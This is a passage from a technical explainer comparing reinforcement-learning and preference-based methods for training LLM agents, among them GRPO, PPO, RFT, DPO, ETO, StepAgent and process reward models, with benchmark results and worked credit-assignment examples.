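| prepare meal | 1 | +1.73 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

GRPO gives the useless inventory check as much credit as taking the knife. PPO gives it no credit only if $\lambda$ is low and the critic correctly estimates that the check made no difference. If the critic overrated inventory checks, PPO would wrongly reinforce them.

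GRPO's errors in crediting individual actions tend to cancel out over many attempts. If checking the inventory has no effect, it will appear in failures as well as successes, so its average advantage will be close to zero. Longer tasks need more attempts, because each action adds noise and each attempt still gives only one result.

### Early results: PPO collapsed and RFT held steady

Song and colleagues compared RFT and PPO in 2024, starting from Llama-2-7B-Chat after SFT on expert demonstrations. Their version of RFT added the agent's successful attempts to those demonstrations, so it still used expert labels. The scores are average rewards out of 100, and "new" means unfamiliar variations of the tasks.

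| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT and RFT | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |

RFT's gain on familiar ALFWorld tasks amounts to four more successes out of 140, so RFT is better described as preserving the agent's ability than improving it. PPO cut that ability by more than half. Song and colleagues attributed this to the instability of reinforcement learning, especially in ALFWorld, where the agent learns only whether it succeeded.

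RFT doesn't always help either. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) started by training two Qwen2.5 models on 300 demonstrations, and tested them in WebShop, BabyAI and TextCraft. In BabyAI, the agent follows instructions in a grid world, and in TextCraft it crafts items using recipes from Minecraft.

| Model and training | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, SFT | 30.5 | 37.6 | 27.8 |
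| 0.5B, RFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 32.9 |
| 3B, SFT | 46.0 | 67.4 | 29.8 |
| 3B, RFT | 48.0 | 64.5 | 36.0 |

The smaller model improved on every test, but the larger one got slightly worse on BabyAI. Each test had only 90 to 100 tasks, so chance could explain a difference of two or three points. Still, the smaller model may have had more to gain from practising what it could already sometimes do.

Later work trained PPO successfully in ALFWorld, so its 2024 collapse there was not a general result. *SAPO* (2026) reports a 93.0% success rate for PPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model than Llama-2-7B, and up to 97.9% in its other runs. GRPO reached 72.8% with the same small model. Some newer work still uses an all-or-nothing reward. *VH-GPO* (2026), for example, gives 10 points for completing an ALFWorld task and none for partial progress. A binary reward therefore can't explain the 2024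 collapse by itself. Newer base models and better-tuned training probably made much of the difference.

PPO's scores still vary widely between papers. *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists PPO at 54.4% and 80.4% in ALFWorld for two models. In AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, it reports 24.8 for GRPO and 19.1 for PPO. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its PPO scores from earlier reports and warns that they are not matched comparisons. A low score for PPO or GRPO in a paper that proposes a rival method is weak evidence against the algorithm.

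### When is a critic worth its cost?

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO more carefully, using the same update rule for both in over 1,200 training runs. In the longest tasks, a Qwen3.5-4B agent typed commands into a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, and hidden tests scored the result. The table shows the agent's average score on two benchmarks of terminal tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite. The untrained model scored 18.0.

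| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, more reliance on critic | PPO, less reliance on critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO had a clear lead with the smaller batches and none with the largest. Wei and colleagues explain this by how closely an estimated gradient points in the direction of the true one. They approximate the expected cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match, as

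$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts per update, $\nu$ measures the noise, and $c$ is the cosine that would remain with unlimited attempts. A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but can't correct a critic's consistent errors, which lower $c$.

In a simulated running robot, GRPO's noise $\nu$ rose from 144 to 4,032 as attempts lengthened from 5 actions to 200. Suppose a hypothetical PPO's critic cuts $\nu$ from 4,032 to 1,000 but also lowers $c$ from GRPO's 1 to 0.9. With 128 attempts, PPO's cosine would be higher, at 0.30 compared with GRPO's 0.18. With 65,536 attempts, GRPO's would be higher, at 0.97 compared with 0.89.

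A critic can save more compute than it uses when each update has few attempts. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update slightly outscored GRPO with 512. PPO used an estimated 91 GPU-hours, plus about 50 to train the critic beforehand, compared with about 342 for GRPO. With 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO matched PPO while using 18–29% less compute.

The terminal results call for caution because each comes from a single training run, and because the critic could see the grading tests and the target state, which were hidden from the agent. In a separate experiment on maths problems, a critic without that extra information did about as well, but Wei and colleagues don't report the same check for terminal tasks.

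Running the environment can take longer than running the model. Zhou and colleagues calculate the execution time for a training example by multiplying the number of attempts, the steps in each attempt, and the time per step. In machine-learning engineering, one step may involve training a whole model, which took nearly 200 seconds on average. At that rate, 8 attempts of 20 steps require almost nine hours of execution for a single task. Zhou and colleagues made this kind of training practical by building artificial tasks with only 50 to 200 data samples, which ran in under 15 seconds.

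### What sparse rewards cost

On hard tasks, most of GRPO's groups may contain only failures and so be useless for training. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts includes both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n$$

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to argue that outcome-only training often fails because the groups are too small. For a task with a 5% success rate, a group of 8 is useful 34% of the time and a group of 32 is useful 81% of the time. The formula also shows why learning slows near the end of training, when the agent succeeds at almost everything.

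Some trainers keep sampling until they have enough groups with mixed results, and some give partial credit. In *SETA* (2026), the share of terminal tasks with a useful range of rewards rose from 49% to 86% when the reward was the fraction of tests passed instead of all or nothing. Papers often call this a dense reward, but the agent still gets only one number per attempt.

Pu and colleagues found little benefit from partial credit when groups were large. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld with groups of 32 attempts and an all-or-nothing reward, then changed one setting at a time. Switching to partial credit lowered the score by 1.8 points, which may be due to chance because they ran each variant once. Reducing the group size to 8 lowered the score by 16.4 points, but it also cut the total number of attempts by three-quarters. Leaving out the hardest tasks lowered the score by 6.0 points,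 although earlier work had excluded such tasks as harmful.

Keeping the policy stable mattered as much as finding successes. Using each batch for two updates instead of one lowered performance by 17.4 points, which suggests that PPO-style clipping doesn't make it safe to reuse old attempts. Removing the KL penalty lowered performance by 7.0 points. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also found that GRPO depended on this penalty in a small artificial task with a single final reward. Removing it raised GRPO's error on the shortest sequences from 14.5% to 66.6%, though even with the penalty, the error reached 50.4% as the sequences got longer.

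Larger groups don't help enough when the agent almost never succeeds at a task. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 32 attempts has a 0.3% chance of including a success. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) found that training with outcome rewards made no progress on extremely hard maths problems, while training with rewards for completing segments of the solution did. But the method takes those segments from a reference solution to each problem, so it still needs a kind of expert label.

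### Outcome rewards now work on long tasks

Pu and colleagues' agent improved substantially by learning only from the outcomes of its own attempts. It was trained on AppWorld, where tasks take dozens of turns and tests check the final state. Training raised its average success rate from 32.4% to 83.2% on ordinary test tasks and from 19.7% to 66.1% on a harder set that included unfamiliar apps. The agent saw no demonstrations of the tasks and trained on only 90 of them, but it made about 259,000 attempts.

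This result bears on whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes its existing ones more reliable. In its leaderboard run, the trained agent solved 86.9% of the ordinary tasks with one attempt at each, while the original model solved 58.9% with four. Pu and colleagues conclude that training added abilities that resampling the original model can't produce. Four attempts are too few to establish this, because the original model might have solved many more tasks with a hundred attempts at each.

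The same approach raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs from real reports, from 31.3% to 47.9%. For this task, Pu and colleagues added a small penalty for attempts that produced no usable patch.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained models on 13,565 artificial terminal tasks with a variant of GRPO. Qwen 3.5 9B improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but the newer Qwen 3.6 27B barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.9%. Runs often collapsed after 300 steps, though fixing faults in the software that ran the tasks could be enough to let a run continue smoothly to 1,000. A crash in this software looks the same as a failed attempt, so training can penalize good actions.

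### What outcome-based training still depends on

RFT, PPO and GRPO don't need demonstrations in principle, and some recent projects train without them. Ivison and colleagues skipped SFT for Qwen 3.5 because existing demonstration datasets lowered its performance by as much as 10 points. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *One Tool Is Enough*, applied GRPO directly to off-the-shelf models, training them to find the code responsible for a bug. The 7-billion-parameter model's score for finding the right functions rose from 16.2 to 27.5 out of 100. However, the team dropped any training task on which a model had scored zero in all 16 trial attempts, so the agent learned only from tasks on which some success was already possible.

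Many other runs begin with imitation. In *T1* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised a model's Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by 5.6 points before reinforcement learning added another 14.6. Runs that skip this stage still start from models already trained to follow instructions and use tools, probably with many demonstrations.

Training also requires a way to determine whether each attempt succeeded. Zhang and colleagues compared the agent's answers with the code that human programmers had changed to fix each bug. Ivison and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write the tasks and tests, then had GPT-5.6 Sol inspect them. It flagged 76.4% of the tasks for having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer. Repairing the tasks raised the trained agent's score on TB-Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%.

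A program still calculated the reward during that training, so it was not AI feedback in the usual sense, but the agent was learning from a model's definition of success. A stronger model may not be needed to write the tasks, since writing a task with a checkable answer can be easier than solving it. When Qwen 3.5 9B wrote and repaired a smaller set of tasks for itself, it still reached 62.0%.

When the reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeds or fails, it remains sparse under RFT, GRPO and PPO. PPO's critic produces a score at every step, but it learns those scores from the same final results. Each score is a prediction of success, and developers could check whether these predictions are calibrated. RFT and GRPO don't produce such predictions, and none of the three algorithms trains the agent to state its own confidence accurately.

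## Do preference pairs remove the need for an expert?

It is often easier to say which of two attempts was better than to demonstrate the task or score each attempt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by making the preferred attempt more probable relative to the rejected one. It needs no critic or separate reward model, but the pairs may still come from an expert.

### How DPO turns a reward into a comparison

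Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective: maximise the reward minus a KL penalty. For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, this objective can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$$

where

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

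The normaliser $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It doesn't depend on the policy $\pi$, so the only way to raise the right-hand side is to shrink the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. The divergence reaches zero when the two are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

This formula is hard to use directly, because computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every response the model could write. But it also works in reverse. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

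$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons. It puts the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. Both responses answer the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. What remains contains only probabilities that the trainer can compute. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and maximising the probability of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

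$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here the log-ratio $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ measures how much more probable training has made a response.

Suppose the reference policy takes the knife with probability 0.2 and checks the inventory with probability 0.5, and taking the knife is the preferred action in the pair. Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and training moves the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.25, the loss falls to 0.41. The update is strongest for pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

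In the standard recipe for preference pairs, the model writes both responses and people choose between them. People therefore have to judge the responses but do not have to write a better one.

### Comparing whole trajectories

For an agent, $y_w$ and $y_l$ become two attempts at the same task. As with the policy gradient, the environment's replies drop out, here because they have the same probability under both policies:

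$$\log\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

Strictly, the derivation carries over only if the environment always responds to the same actions in the same way. Otherwise, one attempt can beat another through luck, and minimizing the loss still trains the model to favor the winning attempt's actions.

DPO on whole trajectories has much the same credit-assignment problem as GRPO. Suppose two cooking attempts both begin with "examine cookbook". The successful one then takes the knife, while the other checks its inventory, takes the knife and ends up in the wrong room. The first move cancels out of the DPO loss if the agent wrote exactly the same text both times. After that, the update favours every action in the success and penalises every action in the failure, even though taking the knife was sensible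 in both.

### ETO: the agent's failure against the expert's success

ETO, the method that Song and colleagues proposed in 2024, gets its pairs by letting the agent fail:

1. The agent learns from expert demonstrations by SFT.
2. It attempts each training task once.
3. The trainer pairs each attempt with the expert's trajectory for that task and prefers whichever earned the higher reward. It discards ties.
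4. DPO trains the agent on these pairs, with the agent from the start of the round as the reference policy.
5. The updated agent attempts the same tasks again, and the cycle repeats.

The results below are average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat. "Best of ten" means that the SFT agent made ten attempts at each test task and kept the one with the highest reward.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, new | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
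|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, best of ten | 63.8 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

In every environment tested, one attempt by the ETO agent beat the best of ten attempts by the SFT agent. In one WebShop task, a customer wants a hair treatment in the "3pc" option. The SFT agent found the right product but bought it without selecting the option, for a reward of 0.5. The ETO agent selected the option first and earned 1.0. An expert's trajectory also includes that click, but pairing the trajectory with the agent's own failed attempt directly penalizes leaving the click out.

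Some of the gains are smaller than they look. On new ALFWorld tasks, the agent succeeded on seven more out of 134. On new ScienceWorld tasks, the average reward rose by 12 points, but the success rate rose only from 73.5% to 78.2%, so part of the reward gain came from partial credit.

The loop also soon stops improving the agent. In WebShop and ScienceWorld, performance improved for two rounds and began to decline after the third. In ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the agent worse than SFT alone. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and the same expert trajectories.

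Another version of ETO compared single actions. The agent followed the expert for the first few steps, chose the next action itself and then finished the task alone. If it ended with a lower reward than the expert, the action it had chosen became the rejected one. With the same training settings as ordinary ETO, this version scored 8.3 on WebShop, less than half of what the model scored before any training. Lowering the learning rate to a tenth and raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the score to 62.8, still no better than SFT. Mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3.

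The labels are probably at fault. If the agent makes a good move and then blunders three steps later, the low final reward causes the good move to be labeled as bad. Whole-trajectory pairs also contain this error, but they include the blunder as well.

### Without demonstrations, the agent needs successes first

Song and colleagues then removed the demonstrations. They had an untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat attempt the WebShop training tasks with some randomness, and used WebShop's own score to pair better and worse attempts at the same task. They compared DPO on these pairs with RFT.

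| Training without demonstrations | WebShop reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO alone | 12.5 |
| RFT alone | 48.4 |
| RFT, then ETO | 51.2 |

Training on preference pairs alone made the agent worse. Training the agent to copy its own successes accounted for 30.5 of the 33.3 points gained by the best combination, and ETO added the other 2.8.

This may happen because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while both items become less probable. In the knife example, suppose training lowers the knife's probability from 0.2 to 0.15 and the inventory check's from 0.5 to 0.1. The loss drops to 0.42, almost as low as when the knife's probability doubled. But the total probability of all the other actions has risen from 0.3 to 0.75, and the pair contains no information about whether those actions are any good.

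This matters less for an agent that already acts sensibly, because most of the alternatives are sensible too. The untuned Llama fully completed only 7.5% of WebShop test tasks. Many of its pairs probably compared a bad attempt with a worse one, and learning to avoid the worse one doesn't necessarily teach the agent to make a good one. RFT gives the agent specific behavior to imitate, which comparisons can then refine.

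The experiment doesn't show that an agent can always start this way. Song and colleagues chose WebShop because the untuned model already earned some reward there. In ALFWorld, the untuned model completed no tasks, so RFT would have had little to train on. The agents also had one worked example in their prompts at test time. Even the best result without demonstrations was well below the 63.1 that SFT achieved with them.

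### StepAgent: the expert's action against the agent's

*From Novice to Expert* (Deng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) introduced StepAgent, which again compares single actions but labels them differently. It cuts each expert trajectory before every action, shows the agent the history up to that point and has it propose the next action. The expert's action always counts as the better one. The agent doesn't have to finish the attempt, so the trainer can process many steps in parallel.

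The "implicit" version feeds the two actions into DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\mathrm{expert}}\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{\mathrm{expert}}\mid h)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^{\mathrm{agent}}\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^{\mathrm{agent}}\mid h)}\right)\right]$$

The "inverse" version, named after inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward from the expert's behaviour. It trains a discriminator $D(h,a)$ to estimate the probability that an action came from the agent and not the expert, by maximising

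$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{agent}}[\log D(h,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{expert}}[\log(1-D(h,a))]$$

PPO then trains the agent, using the discriminator's output to set the reward for each step, and training alternates between the agent and the discriminator. Deng and colleagues' printed algorithm sets the reward to $\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the action came from the agent. This reward is highest for the actions that look least like the expert's, so the sign is presumably an error. With $-\log D$, an inventory check with $D = 0.9$ gets a reward of 0.11, and taking the knife, with $D = 0.3$, gets 1.20.

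Deng and colleagues tested both versions on seven datasets. The table gives their results with Llama 3 8B on five of them, including Mind2Web, where the agent must pick the right element of a web page, and HotpotQA, where it must combine facts from several Wikipedia articles.

| Method | WebShop | Mind2Web | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.6 | 50.3 | 54.5 | 67.8 | 33.0 |
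| ETO | 65.7 | 54.0 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 35.2 |
| StepAgent, implicit | 67.2 | 55.8 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 38.1 |
| StepAgent, inverse | 67.6 | 55.9 | 64.1 | 76.1 | 37.8 |

Both versions of StepAgent beat ETO on all seven datasets, but only by one to three points. In ALFWorld, the inverse version's lead is about four tasks. The advantage disappeared in the cooking game, where Yao and colleagues started from an SFT model that completed 58.5% of the test games and reached 59.8% with ETO and 59.7% with the implicit version.

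An ablation meant to show that the step rewards caused the improvement compares the inverse version trained on step rewards, on the final reward only, and on both. But the "final reward only" row repeats the ETO results in all seven columns, so it almost certainly isn't a separate run of StepAgent with a different reward. The discussion of how much performance drops without step rewards uses 67.2 for WebShop and 63.6 for ScienceWorld, which are the implicit version's scores. The comparison therefore changes both the reward and the method. The only usable result is that adding the final reward to the step rewards helped slightly, for example raising the WebShop score from 67.6 to 68.0.

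StepAgent needs expert trajectories, though it doesn't need anyone to rate steps. For the three question-answering datasets, GPT-4 wrote the trajectories, and Deng and colleagues kept those that reached the right answer. ETO also depended on GPT-4, which produced some of the WebShop demonstrations and wrote the reasoning in the ScienceWorld ones.

StepAgent treats the expert as always right, so it penalises the agent for harmless differences when several actions would work, such as taking the tomato first when the expert took the knife. Yao and colleagues credit StepAgent with calibration, which is doubtful for the same reason. Its discriminator estimates whether the expert or the agent chose an action, which can be very different from the chance that the action leads to success.

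On WebShop, the implicit version peaked after three rounds and the inverse version after seven. Deng and colleagues suggest that once the agent acts much like the expert, the two sides of each preference pair no longer differ clearly.

### Training on the agent's likeliest mistake

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) uses a similar comparison with more safeguards. At each step of an expert trajectory, the agent proposes four actions. The trainer removes any that it can't parse or that are equivalent to the expert's, then uses the most probable remaining action as the rejected one in the preference pair. An SFT loss added to the DPO loss keeps the expert's action from losing probability. The training data also presents the same decision in several formats so that the agent doesn't learn to prefer a style of writing.

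On τ-bench retail, in which an agent helps a simulated customer over many turns, a Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters had a success rate of 21.7% after SFT and 41.4% with Agentic-DPO. GRPO reached 40.0%, but each of its training steps took 13.6 times as long as an SFT step, compared with 1.6 times for Agentic-DPO. ETO averaged 20.9% with a standard deviation of 11.8 points over three runs, so its gains from 2024 don't seem dependable on this longer task.

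The preference pairs produced most of the improvement on τ-bench but not on StableToolBench, a test of tool use. On StableToolBench, a 2-billion-parameter model scored 57.1% with SFT, 83.4% with SFT on the varied formats, and 90.9% with the pairs added. On τ-bench, the varied formats barely helped the larger model, raising its score to 23.8%, and the rest of the improvement came from the pairs.

Chen and Yuille also skipped the initial SFT stage in one test, and accuracy on StableToolBench fell to 0.0%. The model began producing text that the software couldn't parse, leaving no valid actions to compare. Something similar happened to ETO without demonstrations, though it was less extreme. Chen and Yuille's method also only visits situations from expert trajectories, so it can't teach the agent to recover from situations the expert never reached.

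Other researchers have looked for a unit of comparison between the whole attempt and the single action. *Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) trains on preferences at several levels at once. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) matches related situations in a better and a worse attempt, then compares the two attempts at each match. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents to respect a user's privacy preferences. Because attempts of different lengths rarely line up, it pads the shorter attempt and gives the padding less influence on the update.

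### Can the agent supply both halves of the pair?

ETO and StepAgent both rely on expert trajectories, but the DPO loss does not require the preferred item to come from an expert. In online DPO, the current policy produces both items during training, and a program or a model ranks them.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments, online DPO raised Llama 3 8B's completion rate on test games in the cooking game only from 17.2% to 20.1%, while RFT reached 22.3% and PPO 24.5%. In ScienceWorld and WebShop, online DPO gained less than a point. The weak result isn't surprising, because the model began without demonstrations and with a low success rate, much like Llama 2 in Song and colleagues' test. Training was also light, with one pass at a learning rate about a thirtieth of PPO's.

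Self-generated pairs have worked better when the model first had good supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on multiple-choice logic questions. They sampled several solutions to each question and paired those that reached the right answer with those that didn't. Accuracy on the LogiQA-v2 test was 45.5% after SFT, 47.8% with RFT and 53.1% with DPO. The pairs required known answers but no ratings of the reasoning. However, larger models had written the solutions used for SFT, so the procedure wasn't free of expert labels. The model also had no outside environment responding to its reasoning.

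The ranking can take into account more than success. *COMPASS* (2025) uses DPO to train a model that condenses an agent's history into a short context. The agent tries the task with each of four candidate contexts, and each candidate scores 1 for success minus 0.001 per token. Training cut the average from 2,847 tokens per task to 1,993 with a similar success rate. No expert ranks the candidates, but a person has to choose the scoring formula. Under this one, saving 1,000 tokens makes up for failing the task, although a later filter removes some of the doubtful pairs.

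### When a model ranks the pairs

If no program can score the attempts, a language model can compare them. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for single responses in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The current model writes two responses, a language model picks the better one, and the current model is trained on that preference with the usual DPO loss (*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, 2024). In human evaluations, their method beat both training on fixed preference data and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They could also change what the model learned to prefer by rewriting the instructions given to the judging model.

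Using a model to judge preference pairs removes the human labels, but the judge may be more capable than the model it trains. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributed the gains from AI feedback almost entirely to using a stronger model for the feedback than for the SFT data. Developers had often used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT data and GPT-4 to judge the responses. In such cases the judge still provides expert supervision, through choices between responses instead of demonstrations.

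### Learning from repeated actions

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses neither an expert nor a judge. It looks for loops, in which an agent repeats an earlier tool call and gets exactly the same reply. The repeated call becomes the rejected action. The preferred action is the first later action in the same attempt that differs from the rejected one and isn't itself a repeat. In one task, an agent kept searching for unvisited servers and finding the same one, until it marked that server as visited. Training on this pair teaches the agent to mark the server instead of searching again.

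These pairs need no reward, and they can come from failed attempts. The main tests used CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, and summarized the agent's history whenever it grew too long. "Loops" is the share of tasks with at least one repeated call.

| Model | Loops before | Loops after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
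| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

Neither model saw demonstrations of the tasks during this training, so preference pairs can improve an agent without an expert when the agent is already fairly capable. The smaller model improved almost entirely in efficiency, taking 4.7 steps per task instead of 15.0. Ranking its attempts by success and training with DPO gave about the same success rate, 25.7%, but the model still looped in 34.7% of tasks.

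Both the preferred and the rejected actions were useful. When Chen and colleagues trained the smaller model only to imitate the preferred actions, loops remained in 37.7% of tasks and success fell to 21.3%. In WebShop, by contrast, imitation produced most of the improvement. But RFT in WebShop trained the model on attempts that had earned a high reward, whereas an action that ends a loop may be new without being useful.

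A version that used preference pairs from several environments raised Qwen3-8B's success rate on CodeGym to 30.3%, but it didn't help in ScienceWorld, where the model was already failing nearly every task. The share of ScienceWorld attempts with loops fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, but the success rate also fell, from 3.5% to 1.5%.

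## How can each step be scored from final outcomes?

The version of ETO that compared single actions judged each action by one completed attempt, so a later mistake could make a good action look bad. If the agent instead finishes the task many times from the same point, the effects of luck and later mistakes average out. The share of attempts that succeed estimates the chance of success from that point, and the change in this share from before a step to after it estimates how much the step helped. A process reward model (PRM) learns to predict such numbers, so it could score every step without anyone having to rate them.

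An attempt's result is often a poor guide to the quality of its individual steps. For *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 attempts at tool-using tasks as helpful, neutral or harmful. Across four sets of tasks, 26–64% of the steps in failed attempts were helpful, and 4–14% of the steps in successful attempts were harmful. An algorithm such as GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same credit, so it discourages the helpful steps in failed attempts and reinforces the harmful steps in successful ones.

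### Values and advantages

Suppose the final reward $R$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and history $h_t$, we can define three quantities:

$$V^\pi(h_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid h_t],\qquad Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[R\mid h_t,a_t],\qquad A^\pi(h_t,a_t)=Q^\pi(h_t,a_t)-V^\pi(h_t)$$

The value of a state, $V$, is the agent's chance of success if it follows its current policy from that point. PPO's critic tries to estimate this value. The value of an action, $Q$, is the agent's chance of success if it takes that action first and then follows its current policy. The advantage, $A$, is $Q - V$.

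In the cooking game, suppose the agent starts with a 20% chance of success, and the chance changes as follows:

| Move | Chance before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| examine cookbook | 0.20 | 0.40 | +0.20 |
| check inventory | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| take knife | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| chop tomato | 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| prepare meal | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.20 |

The gains add up to 0.80, which is the outcome of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.20. In any attempt, the gains add up to the outcome minus the starting chance, because each chance in between is added once and subtracted once. The gains of a failed attempt from the same starting chance would add up to −0.20. RUDDER, a 2019 method, assigned credit this way using a model that predicts the final reward from the steps so far.

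The rewards should be the gains, because extra inventory checks after reading the cookbook then earn nothing. If the rewards were the chances themselves, each extra check would earn another 0.40, and the agent could raise its total reward by stalling. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, describes a different remedy from a method called PURE. PURE takes the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of their sum, so a series of safe-looking steps can't make up for a bad one.

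All these values depend on the policy. Taking the knife, for example, helps a lot only if the agent goes on to chop something. Step scores therefore go out of date as the agent learns.

### Monte Carlo labelling: restart and count

The most direct way to estimate the chances is to play the game out. The name "Monte Carlo" refers to estimating a quantity by random sampling:

1. The agent attempts the task once.
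2. After each step of that attempt, the trainer restores the environment to that point, and the agent finishes the task several times with some randomness.
3. The share of these continuations that succeed becomes the step's label.
4. A PRM learns to predict the labels, so that it can score new steps without any restarts.

Jiao and colleagues used this procedure for their logic questions in 2024. They trained a model on the counts because restarting from every new step would be slow and the counts are noisy. The scores let them choose between two solutions that had both reached the right answer, which an outcome reward can't do. Adding these pairs to the DPO training data raised accuracy on LogiQA-v2 from 53.1% to 55.5%.

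The noise in these estimates can be as large as the effect being measured. If the true chance of success is 40%, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 17 points, while the true gain from the knife in the cooking example is 20 points.

Some versions keep even less information. In Xi and colleagues' Monte Carlo baseline, which follows earlier work, a step is labeled 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds and 0 otherwise. A step that leaves the agent with a 20% chance of success would be labeled 1 about 97% of the time, and one that leaves it with a 40% chance would almost always be. These labels indicate whether success is still possible, but they would leave out most of the benefit of reading the cookbook.

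Restarts also require a lot of computation. If an attempt takes 20 steps, finishing it 16 times from every step requires about 3,000 more steps, or as many steps as 150 complete attempts.

The trainer can restart a logic question partway through by giving the model the first part of its solution. For an agent, the trainer must also return the environment to its earlier state, and the text of the attempt may not be enough to do that. For example, a product may have sold out, or the agent may have sent an email that can't be recalled. Zhang shows that records of text, actions and outcomes may not even show whether an action raises or lowers the average chance of success. The proof constructs two environments with identical records in which the same action has opposite effects.

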